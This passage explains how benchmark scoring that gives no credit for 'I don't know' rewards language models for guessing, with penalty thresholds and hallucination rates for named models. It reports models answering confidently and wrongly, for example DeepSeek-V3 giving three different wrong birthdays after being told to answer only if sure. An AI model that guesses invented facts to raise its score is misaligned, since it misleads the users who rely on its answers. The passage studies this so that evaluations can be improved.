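Most tests give models no reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

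Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 400, one abstains and scores 600 overall, while the other guesses, gets 10% right, and scores 640. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the first would still score 600, but the second would score 280.

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores zero, then answering with confidence c has an expected score of c − k(1 − c). This is positive only if c is greater than k/(1 + k).

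| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model that knows Halvorsen's price to the dollar but not the cents can be only about 1% confident in any exact price it gives. It should guess if there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and abstain if there is any of the penalties above.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and penalizing wrong answers by t/(1 − t). (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) A model that judges its confidence well can then do best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, developers have to choose between more correct answers and fewer wrong ones without knowing how the test weighs them. The researchers want to add these thresholds to the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore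 a separate hallucination test.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Web search helps with missing facts, but a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search fails.

### How often models abstained in late 2026

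In its AA-Omniscience test, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions without giving them access to tools. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, much like the yearly rate that Shah and colleagues used for revenues. The first three columns below are taken or derived from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

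| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the other figures. The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is an estimate from its overall score of 48, assuming that this score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as it is for the two Gemini models.)

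Claude Opus 5.5 thus gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). As with the revenue questions, a higher rate doesn't always mean more wrong answers.

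Post-training probably explains most of the range from 4% to 59%. The developers all train on large parts of the same web, so their models should lack many of the same rare facts. But without rates for the base models, we can't tell how much post-training changed each one. AA-Omniscience also covers many topics and does not report a separate rate for figures, so Argon might invent share prices more often than its overall rate suggests.

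Scoring has begun to change too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index that gives 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Under these weights, a model with Carbon's results raises its expected score by answering only if its confidence is above about 58%. Caution can therefore improve a model's ranking, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high place on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Another 10% of the current index comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test on which models still get no credit for abstaining. A separate Artificial Analysis index uses multiple-choice questions from the same exam with an option to decline.

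### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering can remove false figures that a model would otherwise copy, such as outdated populations or the "08080" that an extractor made from a hidden number and a visible one. It can also make a model less likely to write share prices that nobody asked for, because a calibrated model mentions prices as often as they appear in its training text.

Filtering cannot supply missing facts. Suppose a filter deletes 15 million of the 20 million singleton prices in the earlier example. The singleton rate falls from 20% to 5.9%, but the new rate applies only to questions that cover facts in the same proportions as the remaining text, where the deleted prices rarely appear. For the original mix of questions, the limit doesn't change, because the filter is just the first step of the training procedure. The model will also know up to 15 million fewer prices.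 Deleting tickers may still be worthwhile if it frees capacity for more useful facts, but users who ask for those prices will get wrong answers unless the model abstains or looks them up.

Deleting reference tables is worse because it creates gaps that the original data did not have. If a filter removes the only pages with Ostwick's census count, the model can only guess a figure it could have learned.

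Adding abstentions to the training data would lower the limit. If another 100 million examples answered questions about share prices with "I don't know", the 20 million singletons would make up only 10% of the total. But in Kalai and colleagues' framework, these abstentions don't depend on what the model knows, so a calibrated model would also decline half of the questions it could answer. Post-training can match abstentions to what a particular model doesn't know, as Kang and colleagues did by labeling only unfamiliar questions "I don't know".
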